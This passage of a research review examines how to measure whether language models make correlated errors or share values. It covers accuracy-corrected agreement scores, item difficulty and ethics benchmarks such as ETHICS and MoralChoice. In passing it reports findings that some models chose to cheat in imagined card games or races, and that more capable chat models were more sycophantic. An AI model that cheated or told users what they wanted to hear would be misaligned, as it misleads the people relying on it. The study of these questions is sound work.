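Comparing models only within a band matters because a gap in accuracy limits CAPA, just as it limits error consistency. The researchers also left out pairs from the same developer, so that a company's family of models could not produce the trend. Some related models can still be paired, because Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, as its name suggests, descends from a Mistral model but counts as another developer's.

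Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BBH tasks, which give noisier results because they have at most 250 questions each. The trend also appeared when the researchers treated each answer as certain instead of using probabilities, and when they used error consistency, so growing confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

One alternative measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, did not fit the pattern. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it varied widely with no clear trend. This is a little awkward because the measure does not correct for accuracy, and Goel and colleagues expect accurate models to look closer on it merely because they are right more often.

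The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on examples of requests and good responses, than among base models, which lack this training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar examples. In a smaller comparison, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was also higher after instruction tuning, at 0.17 compared with 0.04 for the base versions. After tuning, the ordinary Falcon3 was more similar to Llama than to a version of Falcon3 with a quite different architecture, Mamba (CAPA 0.11).

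This suggests that the later stages of training make models more alike. But these figures use probabilities, and tuning may also make models more confident, which would raise CAPA by itself. The increase from 0.04 to 0.17 could reflect both effects.

### What competence can do after the correction

A corrected agreement score can rise with capability even if training is not converging, because competence can raise the score in ways that correcting for accuracy doesn't remove. Whether some questions are hard for every model is disputed, but this holds either way.

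The simplest explanation is that weak models guess. Goel and colleagues' 130 models include some Pythia models that are hundreds of times smaller than the largest model and probably do little better than chance on ten-option questions. Random guesses rarely match, so CAPA among such models should be close to zero whatever their training has in common. As models stop guessing, their errors depend more on what they have learned and can begin to coincide. Kim and colleagues' sample of relatively accurate Hugging Face models leaves out most of the models that guess, and the accuracy effect there was indeed smaller.

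Better models may also be better at ruling out absurd answers. Suppose a question has three wrong options and only one is plausible. Weak models that get it wrong spread their errors over all three, so two of them match a third of the time. Strong models that get it wrong nearly always choose the plausible one, so their errors usually match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer answers that are closer to correct, and that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares how often a pair of models makes identical errors with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

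Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 20 questions, and models always give the true answer to those 20. Two weak models both miss another 400 questions and give the same wrong answer to a third of them, so their answers match on 37% of the questions marked wrong for both. Two strong models both miss only another 40, again matching on a third, and their rate is 56%. The strong pair's rate is higher only because the faulty questions make up more of its apparent errors.

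Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence that capability can raise CAPA without any increase in shared training. They gave eight models the same general-knowledge questions in 20 languages, then compared each model's answers in one language with its own answers in another. The training was therefore identical in every comparison, but CAPA was still higher for larger and more accurate models. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned from more text in the rarer languages, but that would also make them more competent.

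Correcting for accuracy therefore does not remove the capability confound. If two leading models have a higher CAPA than two weak ones, the difference may come from their capability, their training or both. Comparing pairs of similar capability, some with related training and some without, would be more informative.

None of these results measures values, either. MMLU-Pro's questions cover subjects such as business, history and computer science, where a wrong answer is normally a mistake rather than a preference. Models that share misconceptions about accounting may or may not agree on when it is acceptable to lie.

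### Evidence from newer models

Language models have continued to share errors since 2024. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models in its pool failed the same 6 of 200 MMLU-Pro questions. That is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, and the excess remained when the pool included only one model per provider. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Neither result establishes that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

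*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its models judged which of two replies to a request was better. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, six leading commercial models were right 89% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, or 0.42 between models from different providers. The correlation between a leading model and one of the weaker, openly available models was 0.07. Like error consistency, this correlation is zero for independent models whatever their accuracy. However, a gap in accuracy limits how high it can go, which may partly explain why the last figure is so low.

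On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired replies built for safety research, the leading models lost most of their accuracy advantage and were right only 68% of the time, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.41. Similar errors therefore seem to go with being a leading model in general, not just with scoring well on the task. Capability or similar training could explain this equally well, and the paper does not claim to identify the cause.

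In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a trading task with no answer key. Its 64 market scenarios varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Each model decided how much to buy or sell five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged its orders. They then estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap, subtracted that response, and correlated what remained between the two models in each of the 21 pairs.

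The remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models had higher average capability. This held for both measures of capability, MMLU-Pro scores (p < 0.001) and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous replies (p = 0.001). Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

Whether this controls for accuracy depends on what counts as a correct trade. The closest thing to a right answer is buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high, and Ross and colleagues removed each model's linear response to the gap. They did not remove responses to price movements, volatility or analysts, and they say that what remains can include well-reasoned behaviour. For example, two competent traders might read an analyst's report in the same sensible way. Weaker models may also trade more erratically, and averaging over five attempts would remove only some of that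 noise. The rest would lower their correlations with every other model.

The sample is also small, with 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them make just three pairs with a shared provider, and even a fairly large effect of sharing a provider could go undetected. The two measures of capability also rank one of the eight models very differently. GPT-5.4-nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score but the third-highest Arena rating.

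## Could questions that are hard for every model explain the remaining agreement?

Yes, they could explain at least some of it. Error consistency and CAPA correct for each model's overall accuracy on a test, which in effect treats every question as equally hard. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, both scores count shared successes on the easy ones and shared failures on the hard ones as similarity.

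Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 95% chance of getting any easy question right and a 25% chance on any hard one. Their results on each question are independent, so once we know whether a question is easy or hard, one model's result doesn't help us predict the other's.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 95% | 25% | 60% |
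| Both right | 0.9025 | 0.0625 | 0.4825 |
| Both wrong | 0.0025 | 0.5625 | 0.2825 |
| Actual overlap | 0.905 | 0.625 | 0.765 |
| Overlap expected from accuracy | 0.905 | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| κ | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

κ is zero within each half, as it should be, but 0.51 over the whole test. We would see the same value if one model had copied the other's answers on half the questions.

### Where the excess comes from

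Write p1(q) for the first model's chance of getting question q right and p2(q) for the second's. If the models are independent on that question, their results match with probability

p1(q)·p2(q) + (1−p1(q))(1−p2(q)) = 1 − p1(q) − p2(q) + 2·p1(q)·p2(q).

Averaging over all the questions turns p1(q) and p2(q) into the two accuracies, p1 and p2. The expected overlap, c_exp, is 1 − p1 − p2 + 2·p1·p2. The two expressions differ only in the last term, so on a long test

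c_obs − c_exp = 2·(average of p1(q)·p2(q) − p1·p2).

The bracketed term is the covariance, across questions, of the two models' chances of success. It is positive when questions that are easier for one model tend to be easier for the other. On each question in the example, both models' chances are either 0.35 above or 0.35 below their average of 0.60. The covariance is therefore 0.35², or 0.1225, and the excess is twice that, or 0.245.

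The covariance can also be negative. If the second model found the first model's hard questions easy and its easy questions hard, κ would be −0.51, again with no link between the models. So κ can hide a real similarity when models have different strengths, as well as suggest a false one when they find the same questions hard.

CAPA has the same weakness in a milder form. With k options and wrong answers spread evenly, the 2 in the formula becomes k/(k−1), so the two models in the example would have a CAPA of about 0.28 on four-option questions. The rate of identical wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues used, would stay at one third because it does not depend on which questions the models miss.

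Difficulty alone can even make similarity rise with capability. Here are five pairs of independent models taking a four-option test that is half easy and half hard:

| Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The weakest models guess on every question, so all questions are equally hard for them. κ rises to 0.51 as models learn the easy material, then falls once they begin to learn the hard material. A study that covered only the first three rows would find that errors become more similar as models improve.

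*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, and their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If each model had been equally likely to get every question right, and the models were independent, we would expect all 15 to be right on about three questions. They were all right on 95. Either the questions varied a great deal in difficulty or something linked the models, and we can't tell which from this count.

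### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. One way to make flight-control software safer is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. Safety calculations usually assumed that the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, why this assumption is almost certainly wrong even if the teams never speak to one another.

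Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programmers and wrote θ(x) for the share whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the rate at which both fail over all inputs is the average of θ(x)². If their failures were independent, that rate would be the square of the average of θ(x). The difference is the variance of θ(x), which is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. They thought that unlikely in most applications.

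They gave an example with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If we pick the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% we would expect if they were independent. The difference arises because the same condition sets the odds for both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

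A small variance can matter a lot when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they constructed a plausible example in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and up to a tenth of programs fail on the rest. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Having five programs vote would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Reaching one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

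A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and found that the difference in methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Different methods make different inputs hard, which lowers the covariance in the formula above. Similarly, if companies trained their language models in very different ways, we would expect somewhat different questions to be hard for each model. The covariance therefore reflects both questions that are hard for any model, which are a nuisance here, and shared training, which is the effect researchers are trying to measure.

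### A baseline that includes difficulty

Any claim that models agree too much needs a *null model*, a statistical description of what independent models would do. The formula for expected agreement uses a simple one, which assumes that a given model is equally likely to answer any question correctly. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no null model is objectively correct, and that different reasonable choices can lead to very different conclusions from the same answers.

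They arrange null models in a "ladder". On the lowest rung, only a language model's overall ability affects its chance of success. The next rung adds the difficulty of each question (*item difficulty*), and higher rungs add several kinds of ability, so a model can be good at some kinds of question and bad at others. Each rung can describe everything the rung below it can, so moving up a rung never increases the amount of agreement left unexplained.

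For the rungs above the lowest they use *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from nothing more than a table of right and wrong answers. In the version with one kind of ability, a model's chance of getting a question right is

Φ(a·θ + b).

Here θ is the model's ability (Eckhardt and Lee use the letter differently), b is higher for easier questions, and a is the question's "discrimination", or how sharply it separates able models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

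Take a strong model with an ability of 1 and a weak one with an ability of −1. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, their chances are 84% and 16%. On a harder question, with b = −2, they fall to 16% and 0.1%. On a more discriminating question, with a = 2 and b = 0, they are 98% and 2%. (The 0.1% shows one limitation. A model that guesses among four options should be right 25% of the time, and the formula has no such floor.)

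The researchers choose the values that best fit the whole table of results, with a small penalty on extreme values. They then subtract the predicted chance of a right answer from each result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that fails a question has a remainder of −0.9 if its predicted chance was 90%, but only −0.1 if it was 10%. The correlation between two models' remainders across all the questions is their excess correlation. A shared failure adds a lot to this correlation when the question is easy and almost nothing when it is very hard.

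### What adding difficulty does

Jo and colleagues used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, HELM (72 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (451 models and 11,994 questions). On each leaderboard, they compared four baselines: Kim and colleagues' baseline, CAPA's baseline (using only answers, since they lacked the probabilities), ability alone, and ability plus difficulty.

The first three baselines treat questions as interchangeable, and all gave broadly similar, strongly positive correlations. Adding question difficulty to the baseline reduced the correlations substantially, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result was much the same whether the researchers treated each question or each answer option as an item.

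The ranking of the pairs changed much less. Pairs that looked most alike under the simpler baselines mostly still did once the baseline included difficulty. Ignoring difficulty inflates nearly every pair's score, so comparisons between pairs are safer than claims about how alike models are in general. Jo and colleagues did not test whether the remaining correlation rises with accuracy, so their results do not settle whether stronger models are more alike.

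### When the baseline explains too much

Jo and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from this result that difficulty accounts for most of the agreement and shared training for little. They give two reasons.

For any pattern of right and wrong answers, however closely the models copy one another, a rich enough null model can describe the models as independent. To prove this, we sort the questions into types according to exactly which models get them right. For each type, we give those models a 100% chance of answering correctly and the others 0%. Once we know a question's type, every result is certain, so no correlation remains, even between two identical models.

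As they raised the number of kinds of ability from 1 to 64 in their experiment, the average size of the unexplained correlations gradually fell towards zero on both leaderboards. On HELM, 64 kinds of ability for 72 models is nearly one per model, so the fit at that point is weak evidence about skill.

The other warning is that difficulty estimates depend on which models are tested. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for language models, so researchers infer it from how many models miss it. If the models in the pool are alike, they miss the same questions for reasons specific to those models, and researchers count those questions as hard.

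Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably share architecture and training. When they analysed these models alone, they could not distinguish the excess correlation from noise, and the method classed many questions as either very easy or very hard. As they added other companies' models, the estimated difficulties spread out more evenly and the correlation among the OpenAI models rose, although the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

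They found the same with simpler systems that use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Random forests, a common type of statistical model, looked unrelated when analysed alone and more alike once other types were added to the pool. The researchers then added 25 artificial models, each with a fixed chance of success, typically around 70%, that was the same for every case, so no case was harder than any other. This raised the correlation among the random forests further. Changing the other models in the pool can therefore raise or lower a group's apparent similarity.

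If 54 of 72 models get a question right, the fitted chances for that question will average about 75%, so the positive and negative remainders nearly cancel. Remainders that cancel on every question cannot all be positively correlated. In a pool of m models, the correlations must average roughly −1/(m−1), which is about −0.01 for 72 models and −0.25 for five. The method itself therefore produces some of the slightly negative values that Jo and colleagues found. More importantly, it can show that some models are more alike than the rest of the pool, but it can hardly show that the whole pool has converged.

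This is a serious limitation for measuring agreement on values. Suppose every company's training makes its model too quick to condemn, so that all the models say it is wrong to borrow a colleague's stapler without asking. An analysis using item response theory would classify the question as hard and attribute the models' shared bias to that difficulty, so it would find no excess agreement.

One way to avoid this is to measure difficulty on a different group. Xu and colleagues, for example, grouped images by how hard people found them. But people and language models find different things hard, so some difficulty common to all models would remain uncorrected. Leaving difficulty out overstates how much of the agreement comes from shared training, while estimating it from the models themselves understates it.

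### Clusters in the open models

Richer null models can still help identify what kind of structure the answers contain. Jo and colleagues fitted one with two kinds of ability. On HELM, the language models fell almost along a single line that matched overall accuracy, which left little else to explain.

The Hugging Face models formed distinct clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor or development pipeline, though the researchers allow that other factors may contribute. When they broke accuracy down by type of question, they found no evidence that the clusters reflected specialties such as mathematics or reading.

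This is evidence that a common origin affects which questions models get right, even after accounting for overall ability. Many models in the collection are adaptations of one another, so the evidence applies more to related models than to models that separate companies built from scratch. The label "ability" can also be misleading, because a researcher who used this null model as a baseline would remove the effect of common origin while believing that they had corrected for skill.

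Jo and colleagues suggest that HELM lacks such clusters because its mostly commercial models probably share training pipelines, which leaves little variation. That is possible, but commercial models with separate pipelines and no special skills could also fall along the same line.

### Is difficulty really a confound?

Goel and colleagues also considered whether question difficulty could explain the rise in similarity with capability. They report "only a slight increase in similarity for harder questions" and conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder.

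The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different problems. Goel and colleagues wanted to know why stronger models make more similar errors. One possible reason is that strong models mostly err on hard questions, where errors might be more alike. Their finding is evidence against this explanation. Jo and colleagues asked how much agreement of any kind remains once the baseline includes each question's difficulty.

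Difficulty can greatly raise measured similarity even when similarity is about the same on hard and easy questions. In the opening example, the two models have a κ of zero on both the easy half and the hard half, yet κ for the whole test is 0.51. The excess comes from pooling the two halves and comparing the models' agreement with the level expected from a single average accuracy. A better check would be whether similarity is much lower within narrow bands of difficulty than over the whole test. If it is nearly as high within them, difficulty cannot explain much of the agreement.

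The finding also doesn't fully rule out difficulty as a cause of the rising trend. In the five pairs of independent models above, similarity rose with accuracy only because the better models had learned the easy half first. Whether this happened on MMLU-Pro depends on how difficulty is distributed there and which models are in each accuracy band. So difficulty inflates the level of similarity by an amount that depends on the pool, but how much it contributes to the rising trend is still unsettled.

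### Tempting wrong answers

Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are, but the usual baselines assume that errors spread evenly across them. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models that both miss the question will choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, instead of a third. Independent models could therefore produce the rate of about 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM if a typical question had one wrong option this much more tempting than the rest.

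In the Colombian law benchmark the figure was 87%. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions, often driven by an attractive but wrong option. However, they do not explain how they averaged the figure, and the level expected by chance depends on the method. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. If failing models chose among the wrong options at random, the average would be 67% for questions that two models missed and 63% for questions that three missed. The 87% would then be less remarkable than it looks next to a baseline of one third, and it would not be comparable with the 60% from HELM.

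Their study of the ten hardest questions is more informative about why models fail together, and several of the reasons have nothing to do with shared values:

- Two questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include.
- One concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.
- Two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and the models preferred a specific option that sounded right.
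- One was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Any model, whoever made it, would fail a question that depends on a missing document. The models' preference for a specific option over "none" is harder to classify. It could be a reasonable guessing strategy, since "none" is often wrong in exams, or a habit the models picked up from similar training.

The paper also argues that competence, not common training, explains which models agree, but its evidence doesn't rule out common training. The models clustered by strength when grouped by raw agreement, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same maker. Accuracy alone would produce this pattern. If all three answered independently, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of the questions and with Sonnet on about 71%, because Gemini is right more often than Sonnet.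 Opus and Sonnet could therefore share far more errors than Opus and Gemini do and still agree less overall.

The majority vote among the 15 models is better evidence that they tended to make errors on the same questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini alone at 90.5%, although at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions. If the models had kept their accuracies but made errors independently on equally hard questions, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that on inputs where more than half of the programs fail, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can happen without common training, as long as some questions mislead most of those who try them.

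## What does agreement on an ethics benchmark show?

Agreement on an ethics benchmark mainly shows that both models can tell what most people think about easy moral questions. Researchers who build these benchmarks usually throw out the hard questions, because those have no widely accepted answer to score against. Two models with quite different values could therefore agree on nearly every item if both understood the questions and knew the usual view.

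### Where the answer keys come from

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, the collection from which Machidon and colleagues drew their 500 items. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts:

- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong, such as breaking into a building?
- Deontology: is an excuse or a supposed duty reasonable? Someone who doesn't want to walk a friend's dog might reply that the dog is sick, or that the neighbours don't walk theirs.
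- Justice: is it reasonable to claim that someone deserves something, or to treat a person differently for a given reason?
- Virtue ethics: does a character trait, such as politeness, fit what a person did?
- Utilitarianism: which of two experiences is more pleasant, biting into a sour apple or into a capsule of detergent?

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote most of the items. For the short commonsense items, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment when collecting these scenarios. Other workers then relabelled the items, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement. The longer commonsense items come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers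 vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of them for the same verdict.

The researchers did collect about 1,000 Reddit posts on which readers were almost evenly split. They used these posts, which have no answer key, only to test whether models could recognise a controversial case.

The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test items, their majority answer matched the key on 93.9% of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The filtering therefore left items on which even people from different countries mostly agree. *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, also excludes items on which its labellers disagreed.

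*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) kept both clear and ambiguous cases. Each scenario in its survey, MoralChoice, offers two actions. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios, and three people checked whether one action in each was plainly better. In one of the 687 that remained, a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate. The 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die, have no answer key. The researchers wrote 100 of them by hand and used an older OpenAI model to produce the rest.

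### What a correct answer can mean

A model that gives the answer in a benchmark's key may be predicting what the annotators think, may know what is right, or may hold the value itself. The benchmark score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. People who say that models share values usually mean that the models hold them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their task as prediction. In the justice and deontology parts, they asked GPT-3 whether "most people" would believe a statement is reasonable. A successful con artist would do well at this task because his work depends on knowing what other people find reasonable.

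Matching the answer key shows that a model knows what is right only if the key is correct and not just popular. Nobody will dispute the answer about the pedestrian, and two models can agree on it because both know it, just as they both know the capital of France. A popular view of what a salesman deserves is less obviously correct.

Holding a value means acting on it, or at least preferring to. MoralChoice comes closer to measuring that by asking which action the model "would do", though the answer is only a statement about an imaginary case. Most of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues tested chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios. But at least seven strongly preferred to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven strongly preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon. Some of those models might have correctly said that most people condemn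 cheating if they had been asked that instead.

### Ethics scores follow capability

In 2024, models that did better on general tests also tended to do better on ETHICS. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measure capability. They gave 26 openly available chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results on a common scale. Their capability score is the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models (the first principal component), and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

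The researchers calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, where 100% means the two rank the models in the same order. They repeated the analysis for 27 base models, which lack chat training. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tended to score as safer or more ethical.

| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, all parts | 82.2% | 70.3% |
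| ETHICS, utilitarianism | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| ETHICS, virtue | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| ETHICS, commonsense | 69.3% | 59.6% |
| ETHICS, justice | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| ETHICS, deontology | 38.8% | 45.9% |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 71.7% | 65.1% |
| MoralChoice | 46.7% | 25.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (harm done in text adventure games) | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% | −65.6% |

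ETHICS behaves much like another capability test. Among chat models, its correlation with the capability score is only slightly lower than that of MMLU, a general-knowledge test that is part of the score and has a correlation of 83.2%. The separate parts of ETHICS correlate less strongly with the capability score than the whole does, probably because each part is a noisier measure and combining them cancels some of the noise.

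Capability can explain nearly all of the agreement between models on a benchmark even when it hardly predicts their ranking, so it may still matter for agreement on MoralChoice despite the low figure. Ren and colleagues found the benchmark saturated, with most models scoring around 100%, so a handful of items decided the ranking. But two models that each score 99% must agree on at least 98% of the items.

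The results from base models show that scores on ETHICS can rise with capability without any training on human feedback. Shared training could still affect the scores, because base models also learn from human writing, which is full of moral opinions.

The negative correlations fit the view that ETHICS measures knowledge of what people think. More capable chat models did better on ETHICS but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge may rise with capability while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this for any benchmark without measuring it.

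These figures describe models that are now more than two years old. A small comparison from 2026 suggests that capability still matters, though unevenly. Machidon and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's open model Gemma. The larger matched the human majority on 85.9% of items and the smaller on 78.5%. Almost all of the net gain came from the utilitarian items, where the smaller model was right 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. GaMS, a family of Slovene models based on Gemma, scored about 80% at both sizes.

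### Why raw agreement overstates convergence

The case against reading raw agreement on these benchmarks as pipeline-driven convergence has five steps:

1. Nearly all the items are clear, because the researchers removed the others.
2. A competent model gives the answer in the key to most clear items, whatever values its training has given it.
3. Two models that both give the answer in the key agree with each other.
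4. Raw agreement therefore rises as models become more competent, even if their training pipelines have not become more alike.
5. Shared values from shared training would show mainly on contested items, which are too few to change the total much.

The first step is documented for ETHICS, and the third is true by definition. The second is the most open to question. The correlations with capability support it, but they would also appear if the best-funded companies both built the most capable models and trained them most on moral questions. The fifth needs a qualification, because similar training can lead models to make the same mistakes on clear items. But these mistakes become rarer as accuracy rises, so they cannot add much to the agreement between strong models.

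Suppose 90% of a benchmark's items are clear, with two options and an answer key, and 10% are contested. Two models answer the clear items independently. If both are 75% accurate, they agree on 62.5% of these items, and if both are 95% accurate, they agree on 90.5%. On the contested items, 50% agreement is no better than chance, while 90% means the models have nearly converged.

| Accuracy on clear items | Agreement on contested items | Raw agreement on the whole benchmark |
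|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 61.25% |
| 75% | 90% | 65.25% |
| 95% | 50% | 86.45% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.45% |

Raising accuracy on the clear items adds about 25 points to raw agreement, while near-complete convergence on the contested items adds 4. If both happen from one generation of models to the next, raw agreement rises by about 29 points, and someone who attributed the whole increase to converging values would overstate the effect of that convergence about sevenfold.

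Raw agreement also barely reflects convergence when it does occur. Two strong models that agree on contested items no more often than chance have a raw agreement of 86%, while two weak models that have nearly converged have only 65%. On a 500-item benchmark, a 4-point difference is only 20 items, and the margin of error on a single agreement figure is about 3 points.

The size of the problem depends on the mix of items. If half the items were contested, the same increase in accuracy would add 14 points and the same convergence would add 20. If every model in a comparison scores near 100% on the clear items, capability still explains why all the pairs agree so much, but it can no longer explain why one pair agrees more than another.

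*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which studies whether signals of similarity lead models to cooperate, uses a measure of moral similarity that has this problem. The measure is raw agreement over all 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios, and the paper notes for reference that two random policies would agree about 49.4% of the time. That is a poor baseline for competent models. If two models choose the commonsense action in every clear scenario and match only half the time in the ambiguous ones, they agree on 75% of all scenarios. A reader who compared 75% with 49.4% would mistake the models' ability to answer easy questions for considerable moral similarity.

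Analysing the ambiguous scenarios separately can reveal a division between models that pooling all the scenarios would obscure. Scherrer and colleagues correlated how strongly each model favoured one action over the other, using only the models that answered these scenarios consistently. GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all correlated with one another at 0.75 or more. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, made up of the open models and two from AI21. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences made the four alike. That is plausible, but the four were also among the most capable models of their time, so the comparison does not separate the effect of preference training from that of capability.

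### Can correcting for accuracy delete real convergence?

On some items, training may teach models the judgments in the answer key. Companies pay people to rate their models' replies, and if those people think like the workers who labelled the ETHICS benchmark, their feedback will push every model towards the same answers. The models would then really have converged because of their training, but correcting for accuracy would attribute their agreement to competence.

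Suppose two companies' models each have 75% accuracy on the clear items, with independent errors. Both companies then buy the same set of human ratings, which raises each model's accuracy to 95%. Raw agreement on those items rises from 62.5% to 90.5%, entirely because of the shared ratings, while error consistency stays at 0. The results would be the same if both companies had instead built models that read better, so no formula applied to the answers can distinguish the two causes.

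How serious this is depends on the item. A useful test is whether an equally competent model trained towards different values would answer differently. For the sour apple and the detergent it would not, because any model that knows what detergent does to a person will choose the apple, so correcting for accuracy removes nothing of interest. The same is true of a clear item that asks what most people think, since a model can report an opinion without sharing it.

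The objection is much stronger when an item asks what the model itself would do. A competent model can recognize that dealing from the bottom of the deck is cheating and still choose to do it. If two models both choose to deal fairly, their makers may have trained them to, and a correction for accuracy would hide that convergence.

It is also strong when the key records a custom that a sensible person might reject. In one item Machidon and colleagues used, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation because he sold him a good truck. All three annotators found this reasonable. Gemma and the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not, while the GaMS models were more willing to accept it. Since GaMS is based on Gemma, further training seems to have changed the answer, though GaMS is less accurate at the larger size and may have matched the annotators by mistake.

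This item shows an odd effect of correcting for accuracy, which removes agreement on the answer in the key but keeps agreement on a different answer. The leading models rejected the claim, so they count as wrong together and their agreement adds to error consistency. If their training had taught all of them to accept it, the same degree of agreement would have counted as accuracy and been removed.

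Any two annotators in that study gave the same label on 88.1% of items. With three annotators and two options, this implies that all three agreed on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the other 18%. On a split item, one person's vote decided the key, so a model that matches the key has not necessarily shown more competence than one that does not.

Memorised answers are a separate problem and could affect even the clearest items. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and its development set, which researchers may use for training, contains about 96,000 labelled examples. If several companies trained their models on it, knowingly or not, a correction for accuracy would remove an effect of shared training. But that effect would come from training on the same benchmark and would not be evidence of shared values.

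The objection therefore applies to a minority of items on a heavily filtered benchmark, unless the models have memorised the key. It makes a corrected score a less trustworthy minimum estimate of convergence, but does not make the raw score a good one. For items where a differently trained model could competently disagree, it is better to report agreement separately than to correct it against a key.

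### When people disagree

Benchmarks that filter out disputed items show how models behave when people agree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) included disputed items in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS scenarios, rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and kept 1,618 dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. Each dilemma has about 32 human verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They asked each of ten models for the same number of verdicts per dilemma and compared the share that were "acceptable" with the human share. For example, if 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of a model's were "acceptable", the gap was 30 points.

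The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of people agreed, and the gap grew as human agreement fell. The gap reached about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most evenly divided dilemmas. The models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

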